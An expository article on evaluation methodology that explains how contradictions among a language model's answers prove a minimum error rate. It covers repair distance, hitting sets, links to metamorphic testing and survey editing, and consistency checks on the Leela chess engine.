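# Inconsistency rates as lower bounds on language model error rates

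## What a violated consistency relation proves

An inconsistency rate measures how often a language model gives answers that cannot all be correct. For example, a user might tell the model that Savir is probably going to be at the party, then ask "Is it true that Savir might be at the party?" and, in a fresh conversation, "Is it false that Savir might be at the party?" If the model answers yes both times, one of the answers is wrong, and we can tell this without knowing anything about Savir. The same reasoning applies to contradictory answers about an unproved theorem, even when no one knows which answer is wrong.

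Researchers usually measure a model's error rate by comparing its answers with an answer key. For many of the questions people now ask language models, no key exists or writing one costs too much. Counting contradictions among a model's answers requires no key and gives a minimum number of mistakes, but a low count does not show that the model makes few mistakes.

The Savir questions come from *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026), which uses 14,320 questions generated from templates to test reasoning with words like "probably", "might" and "must". Most of the 29 models tested leaned towards always answering yes or always answering no, whatever the inference. Hasan and colleagues scored each model by the lower of its accuracy on questions whose right answer is yes and its accuracy on those whose right answer is no. Only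 9 of the 29 beat random guessing. They tested mostly models that anyone can download, with a few commercial ones for reference, so the result may not carry over to the strongest systems. But the double yes clearly persists in models newer than the early chatbots.

### The proof

A *consistency relation* is a rule that the correct answers to a group of linked questions must satisfy. For the Savir pair, the rule is that the two answers must be opposite. A relation is *sound* if it holds whenever all the answers in it are correct, and a *violation* is a relation that the model's answers break. The *probe set* is the fixed collection of questions and relations used to check a model. The *inconsistency rate*, v, is the share of checked relations that the answers violate. The *error rate*, e, is the share of answers that are wrong. Anyone with the model's answers can compute v, but computing e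 also requires an answer key.

Suppose a group contains k questions, the model's answers are a₁ to aₖ, and R is a sound relation on the group. Soundness means that if all k answers are correct, then R holds. By the contrapositive, if R does not hold, at least one of the answers is wrong.

This proof requires no probabilities, no assumptions about how the model works and no knowledge of the correct answers. It doesn't show which answer is wrong, or whether more than one is. The relation holds if all the answers are correct, but it doesn't follow that all the answers are correct if the relation holds.

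A violation proves an error only if the relation is sound, meaning that correct answers can't break it. Small choices of wording can make a relation unsound. Hasan and colleagues point out that a question beginning "Is it not probable that..." can sound like an invitation to agree, so a yes may not mean what a logician would take it to mean. They used the "Is it true" and "Is it false" forms to avoid this.

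Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) stated the idea generally in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. Whenever questions satisfy a relation P, their true answers must satisfy a relation Q, so a model whose answers violate Q is wrong on at least one of the questions. They had in mind models that outperform people, on questions where people don't know the true answers and can't obtain an answer key at any price. They mainly used rules without exceptions so that every fault they found would be real, accepting that they might find fewer.

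### An idea from software testing

The reasoning is older than language models. Software testers often lack a test oracle, which is a way to tell whether a program's output is right. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) starts from this problem, which it credits to *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (Weyuker, 1982). It proposes running the program again on new inputs derived from the old ones and checking whether the outputs are consistent with each other.

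One example from Chen and colleagues is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. The program reports that the shortest route from c to a has length 34 and passes through b. If the network is large, nobody can confirm that by looking. But if the links run both ways, the distance from a to c must also be 34, and the distances from c to b and from b to a must add up to 34. They wrote a version of the program with an error in one line and showed that running it on these other pairs of points exposes the error.

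Another example shows why a violation does not identify which answer is wrong. A faulty program for solving simultaneous equations returns the correct solution to a system of three. When a tester swaps two of the equations, which cannot change the solution, the program reports that there is none. The first answer was right and the second wrong, but a tester who saw only the mismatch could not have known that.

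Chen and colleagues also made this one-sidedness clear. They compared their method with the program checkers of the computer scientist Manuel Blum, which are small programs that verify the output of larger ones. Any output a checker rejects is incorrect, but one it accepts may still be wrong. As a rule, they assumed that errors remained in the software however good the last output looked.

Testers now call such a rule a metamorphic relation, and the survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a necessary condition of correctness, which is soundness under another name. The method suits language models for an economic reason that Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, spells out: a tester writes a relation once and can then apply it to any number of generated inputs, while an answer key needs a fresh human judgement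 for every item. In one case that Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, report, GPT-4 had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. It judged the two sentences unrelated, then judged that the second did follow once the testers had paraphrased the input. The paraphrase should have changed nothing, so one verdict had to be wrong. (It was the later one, as it happens, but the check did not depend on anyone's knowing that.)

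### From violations to errors

A model's inconsistency rate v can be higher than its error rate e, so v is not itself a lower bound on e. Suppose a model answers 100 separate negation pairs, 200 questions in all, and breaks 30 of the pairs, so v is 30%. Each broken pair proves one wrong answer, so at least 30 of the 200 answers, or 15%, are wrong. If the model made no other mistakes, e is 15%, half of v.

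The general rule takes one more step. Let there be m groups of k answers each, with no question in more than one group. The answers violate vm of the relations. Each violation proves at least one wrong answer, and because the groups do not overlap, these wrong answers are all different. So there are at least vm wrong answers among mk, and

e ≥ v/k.

The k is there because one wrong answer can break the relation for a whole group. The *lower bound* is the smallest error rate compatible with the violations. If a single wrong answer is enough to break the relation, v alone cannot justify a higher bound. When relations share questions, one wrong answer can break several at once, so the tester has to compute the *repair distance* instead, which is the fewest answers that must be changed for every relation to hold.

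*A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with k = 3. Its models read two sentences and classify whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). If P entails H, and H contradicts Z, then P must contradict Z. In the example, P is that John is on a train to Berlin, H is that he is travelling to Berlin, and Z is that he is having lunch in Berlin. One model labelled the first pair (P, H) an entailment and the second (H, Z) a contradiction, but did not label the third (P, Z) a contradiction. At least one of these three labels is wrong, but the rule does not show which.

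Li and colleagues also noticed that "how often" is ambiguous for a rule with an "if" in it. They checked a version of BERT, an early language model from Google, on 100,000 triples of image captions. It broke the rule about John's train in 1.8% of all triples. In most triples, the model had not found an entailment followed by a contradiction, so the rule held trivially. Among the triples where the "if" part did hold, the model broke the rule 49.6% of the time. Both figures describe the same 1,800 or so violations. Provided no two triples share a pair of sentences, those violations prove errors in at least 0.6% of all the model's verdicts, or in at least about 16.5% of its verdicts on the triples where the rule applied. Both bounds are correct, but they cover different sets of answers, so a bound is hard to interpret without its denominator.

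Ordinary grading is a special case of the v/k rule. Each entry in an answer key is a relation that involves only one of the model's answers, which must match the recorded one. With k = 1, the bound becomes e ≥ v, and the two are in fact equal, because the model violates such a relation exactly when it gets the question wrong. Li and colleagues prove this in an appendix. They write a labelled example as a rule with an empty "if" part, so that the rule always applies, and show that both ways of counting violations then reduce to the share of examples the model gets wrong.

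A violation is more informative when one answer in the pair is known to be correct. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" together with "What is not the capital of Spain?" They kept only the cases in which the model's answer to the plain question matched a reference answer. If the model then also answers "Madrid" to the negated question, that second answer must be the wrong one. GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its answer in 52% of these cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in about 40%, averaged over six benchmarks. These rates are lower bounds on the error rates for the negated questions, with no need to divide by two. In the open models that Yoon and colleagues examined for this, repetition was more common when the model was more confident of its original answer, so a violation of this kind is not a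 sign that the model lacks the fact.

### The exact error rate of separate pairs

For separate pairs, writing out the exact relation between v and e makes it easier to see what the bound leaves out. For example, the two yes/no questions in a negation pair have opposite correct answers, so each pair of answers falls into one of three cases.

- The model gives the same answer twice. The relation fails, and exactly one answer is wrong, because the correct answers include one yes and one no.
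- The model gives opposite answers and both are right.
- The model gives opposite answers and both are wrong.

Let s be the share of pairs that satisfy the relation with both answers wrong. A pair then contributes one error with frequency v and two errors with frequency s, so the average number of errors per pair is v + 2s. Each pair has two answers. Dividing by two gives

e = v/2 + s.

In the example of 100 pairs with 30 violations, suppose that ten of the 70 satisfied pairs are wrong on both sides. The error rate is then 15% + 10% = 25%, but the violations reveal only the 15%.

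Free-form answers need an extra term. Suppose the two questions are paraphrases of each other, the answer is a name or a number, and only one answer is correct. The relation is that the two answers must match. If they do match, then both are right or both are wrong, as before. If they differ, one may be right, or they may be wrong in two different ways: asked twice for the capital of Australia, a model might say Sydney and then Melbourne. Let w be the share of violations in which both answers are wrong. A violated pair then contains 1 + w errors on average, and

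e = v(1 + w)/2 + s.

With yes/no questions, w is zero and the formula reduces to the earlier one. Both formulas assume that a right answer to one question determines the answer to the other, but some relations are looser. Suppose a model answers "Barcelona" when asked for the capital of Spain and "Paris" when asked for a city that is not the capital. The answers satisfy the rule that they must differ, although only the second is right. For such relations, the formula must also include half the share of pairs that satisfy the relation but contain exactly one error.

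### Where the gap comes from

The *gap* is the error rate minus the lower bound, and it has three sources. First, a violated relation can contain several errors, but the violation proves only that there is at least one. Second, answers that satisfy a relation can still be wrong. Third, some answers belong to no relation, so they can be wrong without affecting v.

For paired questions the sizes add up neatly. Let c be the share of all answers that belong to a pair, and let u be the error rate among the rest. The lower bound over the whole probe set is cv/2, and the gap is

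cvw/2 + cs + (1 − c)u,

with one term for each source. To take invented but unremarkable numbers, let a probe set have 1,000 answers, 800 of them in 400 pairs. The model breaks 80 pairs, which proves an error rate of 8%. In 20 of the broken pairs both answers are wrong, which adds 20 errors. Another 40 pairs match on a wrong answer, which adds 80. Of the 200 unpaired answers, 60 are wrong. The true error rate is 24%, three times what the violations prove, and half of the 16-point gap comes from answers that agree with each other.

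A *consistent error* is a wrong answer that takes part in no violation. Cho and colleagues give some idea of how common such errors are. They ran about 560,000 tests on three models from 2023 and 2024, each comparing a model's answer to an original input with its answer to an altered one. They had an answer key for the original inputs. In about 27% of the tests, the original answer was wrong but the relation held. In roughly another 10%, the original answer was wrong and the relation failed. The relation therefore held in nearly three quarters of the tests where the original answer was wrong. Cho and colleagues think this is likely because a wrong answer to the original input often leads to a similar wrong answer to the altered one.

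These figures are rough. Not all of the relations Cho and colleagues used were sound, and only 62% of the more than 900 violations they inspected by hand were real faults. One of their four tasks also often has several acceptable answers, which inflates the count of wrong ones. Still, the direction is hard to dispute, and newer systems make the same kind of mistake. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) documents wrong answers from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 that stay the same under rewording.

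### Why a low rate proves so little

Suppose a model answers every question in a set of negation pairs correctly. Swapping every yes and no would raise the error rate from 0 to 100%, but each pair would still contain one yes and one no, so every relation would still hold and v would still be zero. Checking whether the relations hold cannot distinguish the two sets of answers, so we cannot infer from v = 0 alone that errors are few.

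Estimating the error rate from the inconsistency rate requires assumptions about how errors are distributed. If each answer were wrong independently with probability e, a pair would be inconsistent with probability 2e(1 − e). An inconsistency rate of 18% would then imply an error rate of either 10%, barely above the proven lower bound of 9%, or 90%. Choosing between them requires something other than consistency, such as the assumption that no real model gets nearly everything backwards. Independence also fails when a model answers both questions from the same false premise, since both answers can then be wrong without violating the relation.

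This kind of total failure can also arise in training. Li and colleagues trained models to break fewer relations, using sentence pairs without labels, and warn that with no labelled examples at all the training can push every verdict to "neutral". A model in that state satisfies all their relations but misses every entailment and every contradiction. With a few labels the collapse does not happen, but a fall in violations still need not mean a fall in errors. In one comparison using 1% of the labelled training data, training on the relation "if A contradicts B, then B contradicts A" cut violations from 32.4% to 6.1% of caption pairs, while accuracy on a standard labelled test went from 80.3% to 80.2%. The captions and the labelled test are different material, so these figures do not show how the gap between violations and errors changed on a single probe set.

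There is one exact qualification. With yes/no pairs a violation proves that one answer is wrong, and it also proves that the other is right, since the two correct answers are opposite and the model gave the same one twice. So at least v/2 of the answers are right, and

v/2 ≤ e ≤ 1 − v/2.

Swapping every yes and no leaves v unchanged and turns e into 1 − e, so the upper limit on e is 1 minus the lower limit.

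| Inconsistency rate | Smallest possible error rate | Largest possible error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 5% | 95% |
| 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% |

The upper limit on the error rate gives little practical reassurance, because it is weakest when the model looks most consistent. A model that answers yes to every question breaks every negation pair, and its error rate on those pairs is exactly one half. If a model breaks none, its error rate on the pairs could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. With free-form answers, broken pairs set no upper limit, because both answers in a pair can be wrong.

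## Counting the provable errors in a set of twelve questions

Dividing the inconsistency rate by the number of answers in a group gives a valid bound only if no two groups share a question. Groups in real probe sets often do share questions, because a tester can easily compare one question with several others. There may then be more violations than provable errors. A single violation can also prove two errors.

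The twelve yes/no questions below contain both cases. The answers are invented, so that a reader can check the counting by hand.

| | Question | Model's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Is it true that 91 is a prime number? | yes | no |
| A2 | Is it false that 91 is a prime number? | yes | yes |
| B1 | Does Norway share a land border with Russia? | yes | yes |
| B2 | Does Russia share a land border with Norway? | yes | yes |
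| B3 | Is there a land border between Norway and Russia? | no | yes |
| B4 | Do Russia and Norway meet at a land border? | no | yes |
| C1 | Was Mozart born before Beethoven? | no | yes |
| C2 | Was Beethoven born after Mozart? | yes | yes |
| C3 | Is Mozart's date of birth earlier than Beethoven's? | yes | yes |
| C4 | Was Mozart older than Beethoven? | yes | yes |
| D1 | Is Istanbul the capital of Turkey? | yes | no |
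| D2 | Is Turkey's capital Istanbul? | yes | no |

In group A, the two answers must be opposite. In group B, the tester compares each wording with the next, so the relations form a chain in which B1 must match B2, B2 must match B3, and B3 must match B4. In group C, the relations form a star in which C1 must match each of its three rewordings. In group D, the two answers must match.

Five of these eight relations fail: the one in A, the middle link in B and all three in C. The inconsistency rate is therefore 62.5%. Six of the twelve answers are wrong, so the error rate is 50%. A tester without an answer key has only the relations and the model's answers, and wants to know how many errors they prove.

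Halving the inconsistency rate works for separate pairs but not here. Every relation in group C fails, so halving would give 50%, but only one answer in four is wrong.

### Four ways to count

The crudest way to allow for overlap is to limit how many violations one wrong answer could cause. C1 belongs to three relations and no other answer belongs to more, so the limit is three. Every violation contains at least one wrong answer, so if E answers are wrong, there can be at most 3E violations. There are five violations, so E is at least 5/3, and since E is a whole number, at least 2 answers are wrong.

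A better method is to look for violations that share no answers. The violation in A, the one in B and any one of the three in C have no answers in common. As with groups that share no questions, each violation proves a different error, so E is at least 3.

The tester can also look for a *hitting set*, a set of answers that includes at least one from every violated relation. The wrong answers form a hitting set because every violated relation includes at least one of them, so E is at least the size of the smallest hitting set. Here the smallest has three members, for instance A1, B2 and C1, so the bound is again 3.

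The last two bounds agree because every violation joins a right answer to a wrong one. This is so because a relation between two yes/no questions fails exactly when one answer is right and the other wrong. Dénes Kőnig proved in 1931 that the two numbers are equal in any network whose links all run between two groups like this. With open answers they can differ. Suppose a model gives three different dates in reply to three wordings of one question, and the tester compares every pair of wordings. Any two of the three violations share an answer, so the tester can find only one separate violation. But no single answer touches all three, so the smallest touching set has two members. Two is the better bound, since at most one of the three dates can be right.

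The last method is to compute the repair distance, the fewest answers that must change for every relation to hold. Group A needs one change, and so does group C, where changing C1 to yes is enough. Group B needs two, because all four of its answers have to match and they are split two against two. Changing only B2 to no, for example, would make it match B3 but not B1. The repair distance of the whole set is 4.

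| Group | Relations | Violations | Separate violations | Smallest touching set | Repair distance | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 8 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

In group B, one violation proves two errors. If the correct answer is yes, B3 and B4 are wrong, and if it is no, B1 and B2 are wrong. B4 takes part in no violation because the tester compares it only with B3, which has the same answer. If B4 is wrong, it is therefore a consistent error, but the repair distance still counts it.

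The three violations in group C prove only one error. Database researchers object to raw violation counts for the same reason. Livshits, Ilyas and colleagues compared ways of scoring how badly a table of data violates its rules in *Properties of Inconsistency Measures for Databases* (2019). They point out that removing a single row, such as one with a misspelt country name, can clear most of the violations.

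### Why the error count cannot be below the repair distance

If E of the model's answers are wrong, replacing them with the correct ones takes exactly E changes. The correct answers satisfy every relation because the relations are sound. The repair distance is the smallest number of changes that makes every relation hold, so it can't be more than E.

The proof depends on the correct answers forming one of the consistent sets, so any inconsistency must include at least one error. Without that guarantee, a conflict may not prove an error. In *From Errors to Proofs* (2026), a language model translates a problem from ordinary language into constraints for a logic solver. If the solver finds that the constraints have no solution, the program picks out a minimal conflicting set, whose constraints can't all hold together but could if any one of them were dropped. The model then has to decide whether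 it mistranslated one of them or whether the problem really has no solution. In the second case, every constraint in the conflict is a faithful translation, so the conflict proves no error.

A smallest repair can make the answers consistent without making them correct. In group B, changing B1 and B2 to "no" takes two changes, the same number as changing B3 and B4 to "yes", but it leaves all four answers wrong.

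No argument from the same relations can prove more than 4 errors. The smallest repair changes 4 of the model's answers and produces a set that satisfies every relation. A tester who knows nothing else can't rule out that this set is the true one, in which case exactly 4 of the model's answers would be wrong.

The tester can also rule out some totals above the lower bound. In a linked group of yes/no questions, only two sets of answers satisfy all the relations, and swapping every yes and no in one gives the other. So group A contains one error whichever set is true, and group B contains two. Group C contains either one or three, and group D either none or two, so the total must be 4, 6 or 8. The actual total is 6, and the lower bound of 4 misses the two errors in group D. As rates, the lower bound is 33.3% and the actual error rate is 50%, a gap of 16.7 percentage points.

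### Relations that follow from other relations

The smallest touching set missed an error in group B because the tester never compared B1 with B4, which the chain implies must match. If the tester adds this comparison, it fails, and it shares no answer with the failed comparison of B2 and B3. Counting these two separate violations is enough to prove both errors.

Statisticians met this problem when they began to check survey forms by computer. Greenberg (1986), in *The Use of Implied Edits and Set Covering in Automated Data Editing*, explains Fellegi and Holt's method for finding the fewest entries to change on a form that breaks a survey's rules. One form in the report describes a 12-year-old who is widowed and is the spouse of the head of the household. It breaks two rules, that people under 15 must be single and that a spouse must be married. Marital status appears in both rules, so that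 entry alone is a touching set. But changing it can't repair the form, because a spouse must be married and a 12-year-old must be single. Together the two rules imply a third, that nobody under 15 is a spouse, which the form also breaks. Touching all three rules takes two entries, which is the true repair distance.

Greenberg proves that any repair of a form must change at least one entry from each broken rule, including the implied rules. Fellegi and Holt's main theorem is the converse, which holds once the list of implied rules is complete. If a set of entries includes at least one from each broken rule, there is some way to fill in those entries that makes the form valid. The repair distance then equals the size of the smallest such set.

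However, completing the list can take a lot of work. In another of Greenberg's examples, five rules about six entries imply thirteen more. Winkler and Chen (2002) note that finding the fewest entries to change can be quick if all the implied rules are available beforehand, but that there are sometimes more than 10³⁰ of them. A tester who wants only a lower bound can stop early, because Greenberg's proof covers any selection of implied rules. Each new rule either raises the bound or leaves it unchanged.

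The same structure appears in the diagnosis of faulty machines. Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, defines a conflict set as a group of components that can't all be working, given the machine's design and observed behavior. A diagnosis is a minimal set of components whose failure would explain what went wrong. Reiter's central theorem is that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the conflict sets. "Minimal" means that no component can be left out, so diagnoses can differ in size.

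Reiter counts every conflict that follows from the description of the machine, whether or not anybody has listed it. By this rule, group B has four conflicting pairs, because B1 and B2 each conflict with both B3 and B4. At least two answers are needed to include one from every pair.

Reiter's running example also has a parallel in group C. A circuit of five logic gates should add three binary digits, but both of its outputs are wrong. One faulty gate near the input could account for both, because its output feeds into other gates. Two wrong outputs therefore prove only that at least one gate is faulty. The outputs are also consistent with two other diagnoses, each with two faulty gates.

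Livshits and colleagues give an example in which the bounds are further apart. Their table lists five airports, four of them in Key West, and must satisfy two rules. Airports in the same municipality must have the same country and continent, and airports in the same country must have the same continent. They then change four values across three rows, writing "USA" for "US" twice and "Am" for "NAm" twice. Seven pairs of rows now break a rule. At most two of those pairs can be chosen so that they share no row. The smallest set of rows that includes at least one from every pair has three rows, and the minimum number of value changes needed to satisfy both rules is four.

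The bounds happen to be exact here, because three rows and four values were altered. But the shortest repair isn't unique. Changing four other values would place all the Key West airports in "USA" and "Am", and that table would also satisfy both rules.

### What a fixed probe set can expose

The *largest reachable bound* is the highest lower bound that any answers to a probe set could produce. It depends only on the questions and relations the tester chooses, so it is fixed before any model answers. The answers in a linked group of yes/no wordings split into two subsets, and changing every answer in the smaller subset makes the group consistent. (In group A, opposite answers belong to the same subset.) The smaller subset can't contain more than half the answers, so the tester can prove at most one error in each of groups A and D, and at most two in each of groups B and C. The largest reachable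 bound for the twelve questions is therefore 6 of 12, or 50%. The 33.3% in the example is two thirds of that maximum.

A model that is wrong on all twelve questions shows no violation, like a model that gets both answers wrong in every negation pair. Once more than half the answers in a yes/no group are wrong, each further error makes the group look more consistent.

The maximum number of provable errors also depends on group size. Inconsistent answers to three yes/no wordings of one question prove only one error, so twelve questions in four groups of three can yield at most 4 provable errors, while six pairs can yield 6. A question that belongs to no relation does not raise this maximum.

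The next table compares four ways of arranging twelve yes/no questions. In the last three, all twelve are wordings of the same question.

| Arrangement | Relations | Violations if one answer is wrong | Violations if six answers are wrong | Largest reachable bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six separate pairs | 6 | 1 | 0 to 6 | 6 |
| One chain | 11 | 1 or 2 | 1 to 11 | 6 |
| One star | 11 | 1 or 11 | 6 | 6 |
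| Every question linked to every other | 66 | 11 | 36 | 6 |

A chain, a star and a fully linked group all require the twelve answers to match, so the same answers have the same repair distance in all three. Their inconsistency rates can differ greatly. In a chain, six errors might break one of the eleven relations or all of them. In a star, the number of violations determines the repair distance, but more violations can mean a smaller distance. Six violations prove at least six errors, while eleven prove at least one, because changing the centre answer repairs them all. In a fully linked group, more violations always mean a larger repair distance, up to the maximum of 36 violations. Full linking adds little computation when the relations are simple, because the model has already given the answers and a computer only has to compare them.

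Six separate pairs can cover six different facts, while a linked group of twelve questions covers only one. The table doesn't show this advantage. A model that is wrong about a fact may well repeat the error in every wording, as the model in the example does in group D, and a large group then detects the error no better than a small one.

Linked groups can prove many more errors if the questions have open answers, such as names or dates. A model that gives twelve different answers to twelve wordings of one question can be right at most once, so the bound is 11 of 12. For separate pairs the maximum stays at 6, since two different answers prove only one error however many answers are possible. Groups of two, four, four and two open questions, the sizes in the example, could prove up to 1 + 3 + 3 + 1 = 8 errors. Multiple-choice questions fall in between. If a question has q options and the tester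 asks it in n ways, at least n/q of the answers, rounded up, must agree, so inconsistency can prove errors only in the remaining answers. With four options and twelve wordings, the largest reachable bound is 12 − 3 = 9. If a model gives the same wrong date twelve times, the bound is 0 because the answers are consistent.

If the tester looks up the right answer to one question in a linked yes/no group, only one set of answers for that group is still possible, and the repair distance equals the number of errors in the group. Looking up one answer in each of the four groups would reveal all six errors in the example, including the two in group D, and would raise the largest reachable bound to 12 of 12.

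### Shortcuts that keep the bound valid

When yes/no questions are linked in pairs, a computer can find the repair distance almost instantly by counting the two camps in each group and adding up the sizes of the smaller ones. Relations among three or more answers, or questions with many possible answers, can make the problem much harder. Finding the smallest touching set is NP-hard, meaning no known method can solve every large case in a reasonable time. Livshits and colleagues show that a single rule can be enough to make the problem hard. The survey version is also a standard optimisation problem, which Garfinkel, Kunnathur and Liepins (1986) study in *Optimal Imputation of Erroneous Data* as the task of making a response pass all the rules with as little change as possible.

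With a large probe set, the tester may have to approximate the number of provable errors. An underestimate is still a valid lower bound, but an overestimate may include errors that don't exist.

A greedy search for separate violations never overcounts errors. The program goes down the list of violations and keeps each one that shares no answer with those already kept, so every kept violation contains an error of its own. The search may miss some separate violations. If four wordings in a chain receive the answers yes, no, yes, no, a program that starts with the middle violation will stop at one, although the two outer violations are separate. But each rejected violation shares an answer with a kept one, so the answers in the kept violations form a touching set. When every relation links two answers, that set contains two answers for each kept violation, so the search finds at least half as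 many separate violations as there are answers in the smallest touching set.

The size of a touching set found by a greedy program is not a safe lower bound on the number of errors. Suppose five wordings in a chain receive the answers yes, no, yes, no, yes, and yes is correct. Two answers are wrong, and all four relations between neighbouring answers fail. The program repeatedly picks an answer that touches as many of the remaining violations as possible. The second, third and fourth answers each touch two, so it may pick the third first. The two remaining violations, at opposite ends of the chain, share no answer, so the program must pick two more. The resulting touching set has three answers, and a tester who used its size as a lower bound would report one error too many.

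A third option is linear programming. The tester gives every answer a number between 0 and 1, requires the numbers in each violated relation to add up to at least 1, and finds the smallest possible total. Giving 1 to each wrong answer and 0 to each right one meets the requirement with a total of E, so the smallest total is at most E and is a valid lower bound. Livshits and colleagues proved that this total can be computed efficiently for a wide class of rules. In their airport table, it is 2.5, with 0.5 for each of the five rows. Since the number of faulty rows must be whole, at least three are faulty, one more than a search for separate violations could prove. They found no similarly efficient method for counting the individual values that need to change, and left that as an open problem.

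*BeliefBank* (2021) tries to improve a language model's true/false answers by giving them to a solver, which flips some of them to reduce the number of violated constraints. Each flip carries a penalty equal to the model's confidence in that answer, and the solver may leave a constraint violated if fixing it would add too large a penalty. This makes sense for improving the answers, but the number of flips is not a lower bound on the errors, because the solver might flip two correct low-confidence answers to keep one wrong high-confidence answer. To get the repair distance from such a solver, the tester would have to make every constraint mandatory, give every flip the same penalty, and let the solver run until it proves that its repair is minimal. If it stops early, its best repair may include more flips than necessary, so the number of flips can't serve as a bound.

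### From a sample of pairs to a larger pool

All these bounds apply to the answers the tester has collected, but the tester often wants to draw a conclusion about a much larger pool of questions. Suppose the pool consists of separate yes/no pairs, the tester draws 200 of them at random, and the model answers 30 of those pairs inconsistently. It is certain that at least 30 of the 400 answers, or 7.5%, are wrong. The figure for the whole pool is uncertain, because the sample may by chance contain a larger share of inconsistently answered pairs than the pool would.

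A one-sided confidence limit allows for this. The tester asks how low the pool's inconsistency rate could be before 30 violations in 200 pairs became implausible. If the rate were 11.0%, a sample of this size would contain 30 or more violations about 5% of the time, and at any lower rate it would do so less often. The tester can therefore state with 95% confidence that the model breaks at least 11.0% of the pairs in the pool. Halving this gives an error rate of at least 5.5% over the pool. (The 95% describes the method. Over many samples, it would set the limit too high at most one time in twenty.)

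A larger sample brings the limit closer to the observed rate. With 3,000 violations in 20,000 pairs, which is again 15%, the limit on the inconsistency rate rises to about 14.6% and the limit on the error rate to 7.3%. As the tester draws more pairs, the limit on the error rate approaches half the pool's inconsistency rate, which may be far below the pool's error rate.

The calculation assumes that the pairs are separate and that the tester drew them independently. If the 200 relations came from a few large stars, one wrong answer at the centre of a star could produce dozens of violations, and the formula would count each as independent evidence. In that case the tester should draw whole groups at random and use the repair distance of each.

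If none of the 200 pairs had failed, the same reasoning would give an upper limit of about 1.5% on the pool's inconsistency rate, but no upper limit on the error rate.

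## Chess engines that rate the same position differently

A chess engine gives a position a number that shows which side is better off and by how much. Most positions have no answer key, and because the best engines play far better than people, nobody can look at a position from the middle of a game and correct the engine's number. Fluri and colleagues therefore tested their method on chess before applying it to forecasts and legal decisions.

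Fluri and colleagues mainly tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. It rates a position from the perspective of the player to move, where −1 is a certain loss, 0 is a draw and 1 is a certain win. The engine plays better when it examines more positions, or nodes. The researchers normally allowed it 400 nodes, enough for superhuman play, and switched off nearly all sources of randomness so that chance could not explain a difference between two evaluations.

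### Four rules about the evaluation

The first rule is *board transformation*. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or reflecting the board can't change who is winning. Pawns move in only one direction, and castling requires a king and a rook on their home squares, but all other moves work the same way after the board is rotated or reflected.

*Position mirroring* works for any position. It swaps White's and Black's setups, so the player to move faces the same game in the other colour.

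The *forced move* rule applies when a player has only one legal move. Because the player has no choice, making the move should not change how good the position is for either side. Leela scores a position from the point of view of the player to move, so the evaluation should only change sign when the turn passes to the opponent, for example from 0.3 to −0.3.

The *recommended move* rule extends this to positions where the player has a choice. A position is worth as much as its best move, so playing the engine's recommended move should also change only the evaluation's sign. A small drift is legitimate here because uncertainty about the result shrinks as the game goes on. Fluri and colleagues estimate that this drift is on the order of 1/N, where N is the number of half-moves (single turns by one player) left. That is about 0.025 with 40 half-moves left and 0.05 with 20. They did not count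 such discrepancies as failures.

The recommended move may also be a bad one. In a position from a master game, Leela recommended moving a rook and gave Black a 68% chance of winning. After the move, its estimate was 0%, because the move let White force checkmate. Leela defines the evaluation of a position as the evaluation of its best move. By that definition, both numbers estimate Black's chances after the rook move, so at least one is badly wrong. This is true even if Black had a better move that could have made 68% a fair estimate for the original position.

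### What a numerical difference proves

Suppose an engine gives evaluations a and b to two positions that should have the same value t. Let d be the difference between a and b. The distance from a to t plus the distance from t to b can't be less than the distance from a to b, so

|a − t| + |b − t| ≥ d.

If two evaluations that should be equal differ by d, at least one is off by d/2 or more, because two errors smaller than d/2 would add up to less than d. For example, suppose the engine rates a board at 0.6 and its rotation at 0.1. If the correct value is 0.35, both evaluations are off by 0.25, and if it is anything else, one of them is off by more than 0.25. For the two rules about moves, the tester reverses the sign of one evaluation before subtracting.

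If the correct values can differ by up to g, the same reasoning shows that when two evaluations differ by d, at least one is wrong by at least (d − g)/2. This bound applies to the recommended-move rule. If g is 0.025, a difference of 0.1 implies an error of at least 0.0375, instead of the 0.05 implied when the correct values must be equal.

To turn numerical differences into an error rate, the tester has to decide how far off an evaluation must be to count as wrong. If the tolerance is r and the two evaluations in a pair differ by more than 2r, at least one of them is wrong. Half the share of separate pairs that differ by more than 2r is therefore a lower bound on the share of evaluations that are off by more than r.

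The correct value t can be defined in more than one way. Chess involves no chance, so with perfect play every position is a win, a draw or a loss, and t could be 1, 0 or −1 accordingly. An evaluation of 0.5 is then always off by at least 0.5, even if the engine gives it for every rotation of the board. Alternatively, t could be the best estimate that a limited search can produce. The d/2 bound holds under either definition, as long as t is the same for both positions.

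Two evaluations can differ by at most 2, so comparing them cannot prove an error larger than 1, although a single evaluation can be off by 2. An engine that rated every position 0 would satisfy all four rules.

### The failure rates

For three of the rules, Fluri and colleagues used 400,000 middle-game positions from a database of master-level games. Boards with many pieces and no pawns are rare in such games, so for board transformation they generated 200,000 synthetic boards, each giving both players the same four pieces. They applied seven random rotations or reflections to each board and recorded the largest difference in rating.

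| Relation | Positions | Differ by more than 0.05 | More than 0.1 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformation | 200,000 synthetic | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 from games | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
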